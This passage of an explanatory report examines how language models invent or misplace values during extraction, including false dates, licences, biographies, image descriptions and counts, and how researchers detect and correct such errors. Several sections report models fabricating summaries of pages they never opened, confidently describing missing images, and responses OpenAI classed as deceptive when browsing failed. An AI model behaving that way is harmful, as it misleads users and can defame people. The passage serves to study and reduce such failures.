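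Their own count suggests that complete swaps were rare. Of the 1,372 entries with an error, only 14 had three or more values taken from another source, while 895 had one or two faulty fields. Missing fields also count as errors, so an entry in which the model found very little would produce the same correlations. Checking three fields is a sensible way to detect the wrong paper, but it will miss most errors.

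### Dates on the page

Models do much better when the date is on the page they are given. For *BiblioPage*, Kohút, Dočekal and colleagues (2025) collected 2,118 scanned title pages from 14 Czech libraries, the oldest from 1485. OpenAI's GPT-4o had to return up to 16 details from each of the 410 test pages, exactly as printed. It did best on the publication date, with an F1 score of 96 out of 100, compared with 62 for the title, 44 for the publisher and 38 for the printer. About 95% of the dates it returned were correct, and it found 97% of the dates on the pages.

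Dates are easy to recognise and usually appear near the bottom of a title page. Copying a printed date also leaves little room for invention, since a model given only "1921" doesn't need to add a month or day. The 96 is not directly comparable with the 0.10 for exact dates in the Dimensions test, partly for this reason and partly because the models and documents were different.

The 5% of returned dates that were wrong could include misread digits, other numbers from the page and dates invented for pages without one. Kohút and colleagues do not separate these cases. Misreading can affect results. Llama 3.2-Vision 11B, a small open-weight model, improved its score on dates from 34 to 72 when it received a machine transcription of the page along with the image.

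The share of false dates also depends on how many documents lack a date, as the first section showed. *Lit2Vec* (2026), a collection of about 580,000 chemistry papers, gives a rough idea of how often bibliographic details are missing in scientific literature. Of its records, 1.0% lacked a publication date, 10.4% lacked a licence and 15.5% lacked a journal or other venue. If the papers themselves had the same gaps, a model that filled every blank would invent far more venues than dates.

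### Licences and links that the paper leaves out

Papers often leave out details that are easy to find elsewhere. In *MOLE*, Alyafeai, Al-Shaibani and Ghanem (2025) had seven models read 46 papers that introduced language datasets and fill in around 30 details about each dataset. The models gave the right licence for 15–30% of the papers, the right link to the dataset for 37–48%, and the right link on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, for 22–26%.

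The remaining answers were not necessarily inventions. If a paper did not state the licence, the annotators could use the one on the dataset's web page as the correct answer. The schema required a value for the licence but allowed "unknown", so a model that chose "unknown" because the paper gave no licence could be marked wrong. When Alyafeai and colleagues counted only details that the papers contained, the models' average scores across all fields rose by about six points, to 73.6% for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They give no separate figure for licences.

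Giving the models the page that hosted the dataset worked better than asking them to try harder with the paper. It raised licence accuracy by 11 to 35 points, depending on the model. But it lowered the accuracy of the dataset link by 4 to 11 points for four of the seven models, apparently because they replaced correct links with others from the hosting page.

The software around a model can invent values too. If a model's answer was not on the list of choices, the program in *MOLE* replaced it with the most similar choice. That helps when a model outputs "CC-BY 4.0" instead of "CC BY 4.0". But if a model output "the paper does not say", the program would still pick something from the list, and it might not pick "unknown". Anyone who later found a false licence in the record would probably blame the model.

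### From Singapore's web archive to quoted evidence

*Web Archives Metadata Generation with GPT-4o* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in a working library. Singapore's National Library Board archives too many websites for cataloguers to easily describe each one by hand. GPT-4o wrote titles and summaries for 112 archived sites, and eight cataloguers rated them alongside human work without knowing which was which. The cataloguers found inaccurate, incomplete or invented content in 19.6% of the model's output and 6.3% of the human records.

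Nair and colleagues concluded that models should assist cataloguers, not replace them. The 19.6% figure combines three kinds of problem, so it is not a rate of invention. Omissions were likely because the researchers gave GPT-4o text from only one page of each site, to cut costs by 99.9%. One version of the prompt contained a template for company websites that mentioned contact details, opening hours and customer testimonials. Such a template can lead a model to mention things that a site lacks, much as required fields do, although the ratings showed no significant difference between the versions with and without such rules.

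GPT-4o is now an old model, and later projects have also changed the procedure. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a study of which countries language datasets represent, requires every field in its schema but tells the model to write "Not stated" if the source paper does not support a value. Any other answer must include a page number and a quotation of up to 20 words.

This makes checking much easier. If the date in a record is 2021-01-01 and the quotation contains only "2021", a reviewer can see at once that the month and day have no support. A program can also confirm that the quoted words appear on the given page, though they may still belong to a different field, as "APPROVES" did on the Medi-Cal statement. For example, "Accessed on 3 May 2022" gives the date someone visited a website, not the publication date.

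### Why bibliographic errors are cheap to catch

Many publications have a DOI, which leads to a record that the publisher has deposited. A program can compare that record with the model's answer, which is simpler than checking the model's evidence and doesn't require anyone to read the paper. No such record exists for a customer's mood or a paragraph's meaning, so checking those takes human judgement.

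Checking that a reference looks complete is not enough. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for verifying references, includes complete citations with the wrong venue, year or identifier. It also counts a DOI as fabricated if it belongs to a different work. In the Dimensions test, opening the links would have exposed eight of the 12 false DOIs. The program would also have had to compare titles to catch the other four.

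Rao and Callison-Burch tested database lookup as a way to correct the entries their models had written:

1. A program looked up the paper through Zotero's translation server, which gathers records from several bibliographic databases, with the registry Crossref as a fallback.
2. The program discarded the result if its title was too different.
3. The model received its original entry and the database record, with no search tools, and revised the entry. It had to use the database's values and keep its own only where the database had none.

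This raised the share of correct fields from 83.6% to 91.5%, and the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. Only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct became wrong. When GPT-5 and Claude instead used the lookup tool themselves while searching and writing, the entries improved less, and 4.8% of the correct fields became wrong.

| Model | Search only | Lookup while writing | Lookup first, revision second |
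|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | Not tested | 94.9% |

Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the gain to separating lookup from revision. That may well help, but the comparison was uneven because the two-step program started with the paper's known web address or DOI, while a model that did its own lookup had to find one first. Someone with only a title could expect a smaller gain.

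The evaluation is also partly circular, because the researchers used the same Zotero service to build many of their reference answers. When they repeated the analysis on 694 papers from the three fields where they had also consulted another database, the gain was slightly larger, at 9.8 points. This is reassuring, although the second database did not contain all of those papers.

Even after revision, more than a fifth of the entries had an error. Not having the model rewrite the record at all can reduce the number further. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a test by Szeider (2026) in which direct export from DBLP, a computer science database, gave perfect entries for 82.7% of papers, compared with 28.2% for a model with web search. The program for *HUGO-CS* similarly takes only the title from each article and gets the authors, journal, date and DOI from Crossref. When no match was good enough,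 or several papers had nearly the same title, the researchers found the details by hand. The approach suited these articles well because almost 99% of them had a DOI.

Lookup suits other material less well. When GPT-5 and Claude used the lookup tool, 11.1% of all requests and 18.2% of those for artificial intelligence papers found nothing. Many of these papers are workshop papers or preprints (versions that authors post before formal publication). The tomato page from the first section has no DOI and probably no record in any such database. If its date is missing, null is the only honest answer that takes little work.

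Databases also have gaps. *Lit2Vec* attributes most of its missing licences to the database it started from, and it filled in many of them from three others. Information missing from one database may therefore exist in another. A paper can also have more than one correct date, since a preprint may appear a year before the journal version. *CiteAudit* allows for this when it judges whether a year is wrong. A developer who needs one date has to decide which version it should describe.

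### One date in three uses

Suppose a journal publishes an article on 20 September 2021, but the article's page gives only the year, and a model records the date as 2021-01-01.

If a program uses the record only to label the article by topic, the date doesn't affect the result, so checking it would waste money. A count of articles per year would be unaffected too, because the year in the record is correct.

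In a reading list sorted by date, the article appears more than eight months too early. If the list has one article a week, it is about 37 places out of order. A reader may be puzzled or may miss it, but it is still in the list, and correcting the date moves it to the right place. The same error can be harder to notice when the list is filtered, because someone who asks for articles published since June 2021 will not see this one.

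The invented date is most harmful when it is used to establish who published first. Suppose a rival team published the same finding on 15 April 2021. According to the record, the September article appeared more than three months before the rival's, when it actually appeared five months after. A historian or prize committee that relied on the record would credit the wrong team.

This error always makes an article seem earlier than it was, because 1 January is the first day of the year. Suppose two articles from the same year were each equally likely to have appeared on any day, and the date of one is replaced with 1 January. That article will almost always seem to be the earlier one, but it was earlier only about half the time. So about half of the conclusions drawn from such pairs would be false, even though the year is correct in every record. With only the year, the historian would know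 that the order was uncertain and could look up both dates. With the false date, the historian has no reason to look, and the rival team may not learn of the mistake until someone has published the claim.

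## Descriptions of people and pictures

A program can check a publication date against a registry such as Crossref, but there is no such registry for biographies. A model may fill gaps in its memory with details of a typical career, such as giving a professor an award that successful professors often hold. It may also merge two people with similar names, or describe a page it never opened using only the page's address.

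### A biography that its subject can check

Most tests of model-written biographies check them against public sources, which may be wrong. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, avoided this problem by testing models on his own life. He gave each model the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked every false statement himself. The prompt included no page to copy from, so the test measured recall rather than extraction.

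The abstract mentions 29 models, but the full results list 33:

| False statements | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 1–2 | 6 | GPT-5.1, GPT-4o |
| 4–5 | 7 | Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 3 |
| 7–9 | 6 | GPT-4, Grok 4 |
| 10 or more | 1 | gpt-oss-20b |

Many of the errors were close to the truth. Monperrus received his doctorate from the University of Rennes 1 in 2008, but some models gave the year as 2007 or 2009, or the university as Lille or Bordeaux. Five models made up research groups with convincing names and acronyms, such as "Software Technology research group – SOFT". Such details would fit many careers in his field, so a stranger would have no reason to doubt them.

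Some models also made the same mistakes. Three credited him with an award from the European Research Council that he never received, and three dated his doctorate to 2007. A developer who accepted any detail that two models agreed on could therefore still store a false one.

The ranking is less informative than the errors themselves. Each model answered once, about one person, so a difference of one or two false statements may be due to chance. The counts are also not adjusted for length. GPT-5 nano made no errors, but its answer was the shortest, and the longest, from gpt-oss-20b, was eight times as long. A shorter answer usually contains fewer statements that could be false, and Monperrus did not count the true ones.

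Another model, Qwen3-235B, replied that it knew of no widely recognised figure by that name. Monperrus calls this a different kind of failure because the reply contained no biography. If the task were extraction from a page without a biography, this reply would be close to correct.

Monperrus also tested whether models could find the errors. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with an F1 score of 0.93, even though it had made four errors in the biography it wrote of him. But it could compare each text with a list of the known false statements. Nobody has such a list for a new person, so the result does not show that a model can check an unfamiliar biography.

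OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a larger test based on biographies of notable people. OpenAI's older model o3 checked each claim by searching the web. Without web access, 3.7% of GPT-5's claims were false, compared with 24.2% of o3's, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. With web access, the rates were 1.0% for GPT-5 and 5.7% for o3, according to *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Search helps with famous people, but it can also bring up pages about someone else with the same name. Monperrus could not test for this confusion because he has no known namesakes.

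### A page that the model never opened

In 2024 Nilay Patel, the editor of the technology site The Verge, pasted the address of one of his own articles into ChatGPT and asked for a summary, which ChatGPT made up. Willison explains in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* that The Verge blocked ChatGPT through its robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated programs should not open. The model had only the address to work from, and news sites often include the words of the headline in the address.

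OpenAI later measured a similar failure by asking models questions that required web browsing while making every attempt to browse return an error. It classed 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% of GPT-5's. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 9.1% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 usually admitted that they could not reach a page.

A developer can catch failed page requests without relying on the model. The program that fetches a page can check whether the request succeeded and, if it failed, stop before calling the model. A page that loads but shows only a login form is harder to handle, because the request succeeds.

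### Two false accusations

An unopened document also led to apparently the first lawsuit over defamation by a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, editor of the gun-rights website AmmoLand, used ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation against the attorney general of Washington State. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports that ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link to the complaint instead, it invented a different case.

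According to a filing by the radio host Mark Walters in the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), the invented complaint accused him of embezzling from the foundation and described him as its treasurer, a post he had never held. The real complaint did not mention him.

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost on 19 May 2025, when Judge Tracie Cason ruled without a trial. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes the order at length. As Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, sets out, the claim failed on three separate grounds:

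- **No statement of fact.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. He had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and OpenAI had repeatedly warned him about errors. As AEI, a Washington think tank, notes, ChatGPT had also told him that it could not open the link and had no information from that period.
- **No fault.** Walters gave no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. The judge rejected his argument that it was negligent to release a system known to make mistakes, because it would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. She also treated him as a public figure, so he had to show actual malice, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is true. OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors counted against that.
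- **No damages.** Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual harm. He could not claim punitive damages either, because he had never asked for a retraction.

Goldman considers the case too weak to settle much. He points out that if warnings alone could defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind would be pointless. He also worries about judging OpenAI by its industry's standards, since a company of its size largely sets them.

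In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia, Canada, cancelled a concert that Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton, was due to play on 19 December. It did so because of an AI summary in Google's search results, which falsely stated that he had convictions for sexual assault and other offences and was on the national sex offender registry. MacIsaac told the Lethbridge Herald (2025) that the material came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. Godin reports in *AI misinformation leads to 'mistaken identity,' concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler* that the other man was from Newfoundland.

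| | Walters | MacIsaac |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the accusation | The model invented it | It came from articles about another man |
| Who read it | A journalist on the foundation's board | A community that had booked him |
| Did the reader believe it? | No; he knew within 90 minutes that it was false | Yes |
| What the reader did | Did not publish it | Cancelled a concert |
| Legal outcome | The court ruled for OpenAI | MacIsaac withdrew his claim |

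The accusations were similarly serious, so the difference in harm came mainly from the readers and what they did. Riehl had passages from the real complaint and sat on the foundation's board, so he was unusually well placed to spot a false story about it. A reporter without those advantages might have believed it. The First Nation used the summary to decide whether to let MacIsaac perform. According to his account in Mixmag's *Canadian artist's gig cancelled*, its chief told him he could not come because of his "past criminal convictions".

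Google and the First Nation both apologised, but only after the cancellation. MacIsaac also feared that the same information could have led to his arrest at a border. Correcting a summary does not reach people who have already read it, and MacIsaac had no way to know who they were.

MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario for $1.5 million but filed a notice ending the case on 29 July 2026 (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*). No court decided whether Google was liable. Two of the Georgia court's grounds would have been much weaker in his case, because the reader believed the summary and he lost a concert because of it. He might still have struggled to prove fault, and Ontario's law differs from Georgia's.

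Other courts have been less favourable to AI companies. A Munich court held Google liable for AI summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams, although Google is contesting the ruling (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026; MediaPost, *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims*, 2026). In July 2026 a US judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google to go ahead, which does not mean Google is liable (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). People in Europe may also have rights under data-protection law (see later section).

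The two errors also need different checks. Reading the real complaint would have exposed the embezzlement claim at once. But the source articles might have seemed to confirm MacIsaac's supposed convictions, because they did describe a convicted man called MacIsaac. In a case like his, the checker has to establish that the article is about the same person, for example by comparing first names, home towns and occupations.

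### Three kinds of false picture

A picture field usually holds the address of an image file, and some records also include a description of the image. Checking whether the address works, known as a link check, catches only some of the possible errors:

| Error | Does a link check catch it? | A better check |
|---|---|---|
| An invented image address | Usually | Look for the address in the page's code |
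| A real picture of the wrong person | No | Compare the caption and source with the person |
| A description of an absent image | No, if the record holds only the description | Confirm that the model received an image |

**Invented addresses.** The closest measurements are of links that models give as citations, not links to images. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten models and research agents. Between 5% and 18% of each system's links did not work. The researchers counted a broken link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it from any date. By that measure, 3–13% of all links were invented.

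A broken link was not necessarily invented. About 65% of the broken links from OpenAI's research agent led to pages that had once existed. The archive is also incomplete, so a real page that it never saved would count as invented. The researchers call their rates lower bounds because of other choices they made, but the missing pages push the estimate up. This effect could be larger for images if the archive saves them less reliably than pages.

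Rao and colleagues also gave three models a tool for checking links as they wrote. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify about a fifth of the links from GPT-5.1 and Claude, often because a website blocked automated requests or required payment. The smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

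The test showed only that the links worked, not that the pages supported what the models had written. This matters for pictures because a model that has to fix a broken image address might replace it with a working one that shows something else. The error would then be harder to notice, because the reader would see a plausible picture instead of a broken image.

Extraction allows a stricter check, because a correct address must appear in the page's code. A program can list every image address on the page and reject any other value. It can also offer the list to the model as an enum, which makes an invented address impossible under constrained decoding. The enum should include null, or the model might return the website's logo for a tomato page that has no suitable picture.

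**Pictures of the wrong person.** A photograph of a namesake has a working web address and may even come from the right page. The harm depends on where the photograph appears. It is a small nuisance beside an article about tomatoes in a private reading list, but it could implicate an innocent person if it appears beside a report of a crime.

Chatbots are a poor way to check where a picture came from. The Columbia Journalism Review asked several chatbots to identify the place, date and photographer of news photographs, and only 14 of 280 answers got all three right. The newest ChatGPT model succeeded just over a quarter of the time. Most of the chatbots described the photograph in words and searched for those words. Reverse image search compares the picture's visual patterns with a database of pictures, so it is better suited to finding the original and its caption.

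**Descriptions of absent images.** OpenAI tested whether models would answer questions about absent images by removing the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for its successor, GPT-5. During training, OpenAI had removed important content from some requests and rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it could not complete them. The test closely resembled that training, so GPT-5's rate may differ in other situations.

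Later models did worse on versions of the same test. OpenAI reports these rates for prompts with strict and lenient rules about the form of the answer:

| Model | Strict rules | Lenient rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI partly blames prompts such as "Only output an integer", which pose the same problem as Usman's required fields. Such prompts cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 still answered more than half the questions under the lenient rules. OpenAI also found that deceptive responses in ordinary use fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.1 to 1.6% with GPT-5.2. A developer who looked only at that overall figure would have missed the problem with absent images.

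Other companies' models have the same weakness. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked questions about missing images in 20 categories. On average, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confidently described these images more than 60% of the time. With instructions common in AI testing, most did so 90–100% of the time. The descriptions included details such as car number plates and expiry dates. GPT-5 was among the models tested, so its 9% on charts probably depends on the type of question as well as the model.

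A model can describe a picture correctly without access to it. Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks and found that four models kept, on average, 70–80% of their accuracy. Something similar could happen with author photographs, since "a smiling person in front of a bookshelf" would fit many of them.

A program can easily detect a missing image by checking whether a file is attached before it calls the model. Blank and unrelated images are harder to detect. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) included both in a test of 14 models, which answered without relevant visual evidence 57–75% of the time. A separate program that measured how well each image matched the question reduced this to 7.5%.

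Training can also help. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that training ten models to decline such questions lowered their rate of unsupported answers from 45–88% to 3–18%. The models stopped answering questions about blank images altogether, but also refused some questions about valid ones. Most of the remaining errors involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as one medical scan in place of another. A portrait of the wrong person is a similar case, so someone may still need to check for it.

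## Categories, counts and pooled results in research

Researchers extract thousands of values and then browse, count or average them. They rarely act on a single value, so the harm an error does depends on how they use the whole collection.

### Sorting papers by topic

*LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a model to survey research on the limitations of language models. The researchers started with about 246,000 papers and kept the 64,110 whose title or abstract contained a relevant keyword. A model then used the abstracts to identify 14,648 papers that discuss limitations, and clustering programs grouped these by topic, such as reasoning or hallucination. The researchers chose the model and prompt by comparing the output of three models and five prompts with expert labels for 445 papers.

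A reader who finds a translation paper in the hallucination group can see the mistake from the title and loses only a moment. A paper filed under the wrong topic is harder to find, but a keyword search may still locate it. An invented date would not affect the topic label, as with the misdated journal article earlier.

The labels matter more once they are counted. Kostikova and colleagues also report that papers on limitations made up more than 30% of language-model papers in early 2025. Every label contributes to that figure, and dates now matter too, because they determine the year in which each paper is counted. The researchers took the dates from the sites that host the papers, so the model could not have invented any.

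### From labels to a count

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 papers belong to a category, a true share of 10%. The model finds 90% of those papers (its sensitivity) and wrongly includes 5% of the others (its false-positive rate).

| | In the category | Not in the category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Papers the model puts in the category | 900 | 450 | 1,350 |

The model labels 94.5% of the papers correctly, but the measured share is 13.5% when the true share is 10%. Nine times as many papers are outside the category as in it, so wrong inclusions outnumber misses. At the same error rates, the two would cancel out only if a third of the papers belonged to the category, and the model would undercount if more did.

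Trends suffer too. If the true share doubled to 20%, the measured share would rise from 13.5% to 22%, an increase of only 63%.

If *t* is the true share, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, the measured share is *p* = *st* + *f*(1 − *t*). Solving for *t* gives the correction:

*t* = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here that is (13.5% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 10%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and researchers now apply it to language models. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, used it to correct the estimated share of promotional posts from 23.9% to 15.0%.

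The correction fixes the total but doesn't change any labels. The 450 wrongly included papers are still in the category, and nobody knows which they are. That is acceptable in a survey, but the correction would not help someone whose label triggers official action.

### The hand-labelled sample

To find *s* and *f*, someone has to label a sample by hand and compare it with the model's labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the size of the sample affects the result. When the model has labelled a very large collection, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

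[(1 − *t*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀ + *t*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁] / (*s* − *f*)²

where *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of hand-labelled documents outside and inside the category. In one of their examples, the sensitivity is 90%, the false-positive rate is 30% and the measured share is 30%. About 200 hand labels, split equally between the two groups, then give a 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points.

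For the 10% category above, a random sample of 200 papers would contain about 20 from the category and 180 others. The formula gives a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points either way. Using only the 200 hand labels would give 4.2 points, so adding the machine labels reduces the margin about as much as 50 extra hand labels would. A margin of 2 points would require nearly 700 hand labels, along with the machine labels.

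Other methods give more precise estimates from the same labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes one of them, PPI++, as reducing the variance by choosing how far to rely on the model. PPI++ could reduce the margin in this example to about 2.8 points. But Lee and colleagues show that existing alternatives can be biased when the hand-labelled sample has a different mix of documents from the full collection.

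The simpler correction can still work when the sample and the data have different mixes of categories, if the model's error rates are the same in both. The error rates may differ if the sample is unusually easy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) therefore recommends drawing the sample by the same method as the data.

The hand labels may also be wrong. Two people labelled the sample for *AraCrypto-ML*. The corrected share of educational posts was 12.7% with the first person's labels alone and 24.0% with the second's, while the model's uncorrected figure was 23.3%. Switching annotators therefore changed the estimate more than the correction did.

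Rare categories are the hardest to count accurately. If only ten of the 10,000 papers belonged to the category, the same model would find nine of them and wrongly include about 500 others. The measured share would be 5.1% instead of 0.1%. If the false-positive rate estimated from the hand-labelled sample were 5.2% instead of 5%, the corrected share would be below zero.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) describes this problem in police crash reports, roughly one in a thousand of which mentions pregnancy. The researchers applied the correction only to reports that an earlier search had flagged, 78% of which were real cases. This kept the correction stable, but the correction could not recover cases the search had missed.

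### Errors linked to the variable under study

A single correction for the whole collection assumes that the model makes errors at the same rate throughout. Suppose a researcher compares papers from universities with papers from companies, and 10% of each group belong to the category being counted. The model finds 90% of these papers in both groups. Its false-positive rate is 5% for the university papers but 10% for the company papers, perhaps because their abstracts use more promotional language. The measured shares are 13.5% and 18%, so the groups appear to differ by 4.5 percentage points although their true shares are equal.

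More data make this worse. A difference of 4.5 points could easily be due to chance with 200 papers in each group, but it would be statistically significant with 1,000. Averaging removes errors that are as likely to push a result up as down, but here the additional errors all raise the figure for companies.

Even if the errors average zero overall, they can still distort a comparison between groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) proves this for two groups of equal size. If a model scores one group *δ*/2 too high and the other *δ*/2 too low, its average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is wrong by *δ*.

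Invented values are especially prone to this problem, because a model without evidence often guesses from the rest of the document. An analyst who used GPT-5.5's records of Usman's support tickets to test whether repeated contacts frustrate customers might find that they do only because of the model's guesses. Irrelevant cues can also affect labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that signs of prestige shifted labels by 12–13 points, and recommends letting the model answer "cannot judge".

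In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records to show that the pattern of errors can matter more than their number. Half the patients received a new antibiotic, and three artificial labellers recorded who had a bad reaction. The drug's true effect was a logistic regression coefficient of 1.0.

| Accuracy | Pattern of errors | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 85.0% | Random | 0.62 |
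| 93.6% | Misses more reactions to the new drug | 0.37 |
| 93.8% | Misses more reactions to the older drug | 1.43 |

The least accurate labeller produced the estimate closest to the true value, though it was still too low because random mislabelling makes two groups look more alike. The second labeller was right far more often but made the drug look much safer than it was.

Yang and Wang also had eight models relabel the texts from two published studies. One study had found that Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it links them to bad news. Labels from two of the models reversed that result. The original labels came from crowd workers and may also be wrong, but the finding clearly depends on who or what does the labelling. The other study was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils. Labels from all eight models confirmed that the programme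 improved the pupils' writing, with effects between 0.19 and 0.35, compared with 0.44 from human graders.

### How often the conclusion changes

Two studies cannot show how common such changes are. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested this on a much larger scale:

1. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as judging whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing.
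2. They had 18 models label the texts with several prompts each, which produced 13 million labels.
3. They formed 2,361 hypotheses that compare two groups, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.
4. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with each set of model labels.

A conclusion counted as false if the model's labels showed a significant difference that the human labels did not, failed to show one that the human labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction. The rate of false conclusions was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. Random labels would have given a rate of 53%.

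These rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o, the best model, found a difference in 26% of the cases without one. Where there was a difference, it missed it in 32% of cases and got the direction wrong in 4%. The 31% is not an estimate of how many published findings are false, because that also depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are true. The 31% also includes some trivial changes, because a result can cross the conventional significance threshold when the estimate has barely moved.

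All the models are from the GPT-4o generation or earlier, and larger ones did better, so current models would probably make fewer errors. But on one task, even a model with an F1 score of 96% led to false conclusions 16% of the time.

The term "LLM hacking" in the title also covers deliberate manipulation, in which a researcher tries combinations of models and prompts until one gives the desired answer. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination made a difference look significant.

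### Correcting a comparison

Baumann and colleagues tested several ways to repair the estimates with between 25 and 1,000 expert labels. One of them, design-based supervised learning (DSL), works like this in its simplest form:

1. Experts label a random sample, say 500 of 10,000 documents, so each document has a 5% chance of selection.
2. For each document in the sample, a program subtracts the model's label from the expert's and divides the result by 0.05.
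3. It adds that number to the model's label. Documents outside the sample keep the model's label.
4. The researcher runs the analysis on the adjusted values.

If the model gave a document the label 1 and the expert gave it 0, the adjusted value is 1 − 20 = −19. This negative value offsets about 19 similar errors among documents that no expert read. Because the sample is random, the adjustments are right on average even when the model makes more errors in one group than in the other.

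The drawback is that a few very large adjustments can dominate the result and make it noisy. DSL and a related method greatly reduced the number of false differences, but they missed real ones up to 60 percentage points more often than mixing human and model labels did.

Using 1,000 expert labels without a model led to false conclusions about 20% of the time, which was better on average than any of the corrections. This may be partly because the datasets were small enough that the expert labels could cover as much as 70% of one. Machine labels may be more useful in collections of millions of items. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) demonstrates free software for DSL, so trying it requires little beyond the expert labels.

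### Substitute dates

A document can contain many plausible values for a field without containing the right one. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, ran into this problem when they measured how far the models tested in academic papers lag behind the best model available at the time. They needed the date each team ran its tests, but only 877 of 4,757 full texts (18.4%) stated it.

Their prompt told the extraction model not to use any of these dates instead:

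- the submission, acceptance or publication date of the paper
- the copyright year
- the release date of the tested model or the end of its training data
- the publication date of a benchmark or the collection date of a dataset
- the date of an earlier study

Such substitutes are tempting because each is a real date in the right format and is often close to the missing one. They also pass a simple text search, as "APPROVES" did on the Medi-Cal statement.

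Substitute dates would have distorted the audit's measure of how old models were when they were tested. Suppose a company releases the best available model in June, a team tests it the following January, and a journal publishes the paper in July. The model was seven months old at testing. Using the publication date as the test date would make it thirteen months old, and using the release date would make it zero months old. Averaging over thousands of papers would not remove the error if the extraction model usually used the same substitute. Usman's results suggest that a ban on substitute dates works best if the schema also allows the date to be blank.

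Gringras and Salahshoor openly used a fixed rule to fill in missing test dates. They assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. With these estimates, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one on an index of AI capability. The median was 3.52 points for the 746 papers that stated a usable date and tested a model with a score on that index.

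The lag is therefore real, but its size is uncertain. The 180-day rule may exaggerate it, or teams that report their dates may also use newer models. Readers can see this uncertainty because the researchers kept stated and estimated dates separate. If the extraction model had silently filled in the missing dates, all the papers would have looked equally well documented.

### Extracting data for a meta-analysis

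A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. According to Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, one that covers 50 to 150 studies can take two to three years of a PhD project. They tested whether models could extract the data for an existing meta-analysis of intercropping, the practice of growing two or more crops together. Six open-weight models had to fill in 42 fields for each experiment in 90 papers, using three systems:

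- **Direct.** The model received the paper and the schema and returned the records.
- **Two-step workflow.** The model first marked the relevant passages, then built the records from them.
- **Multi-agent.** A planner assigned the work to four agents, which identified values, marked them in the text, drafted records and refined them.

The simplest system did best. It had the highest score with all six models and was also the most likely to return any records at all:

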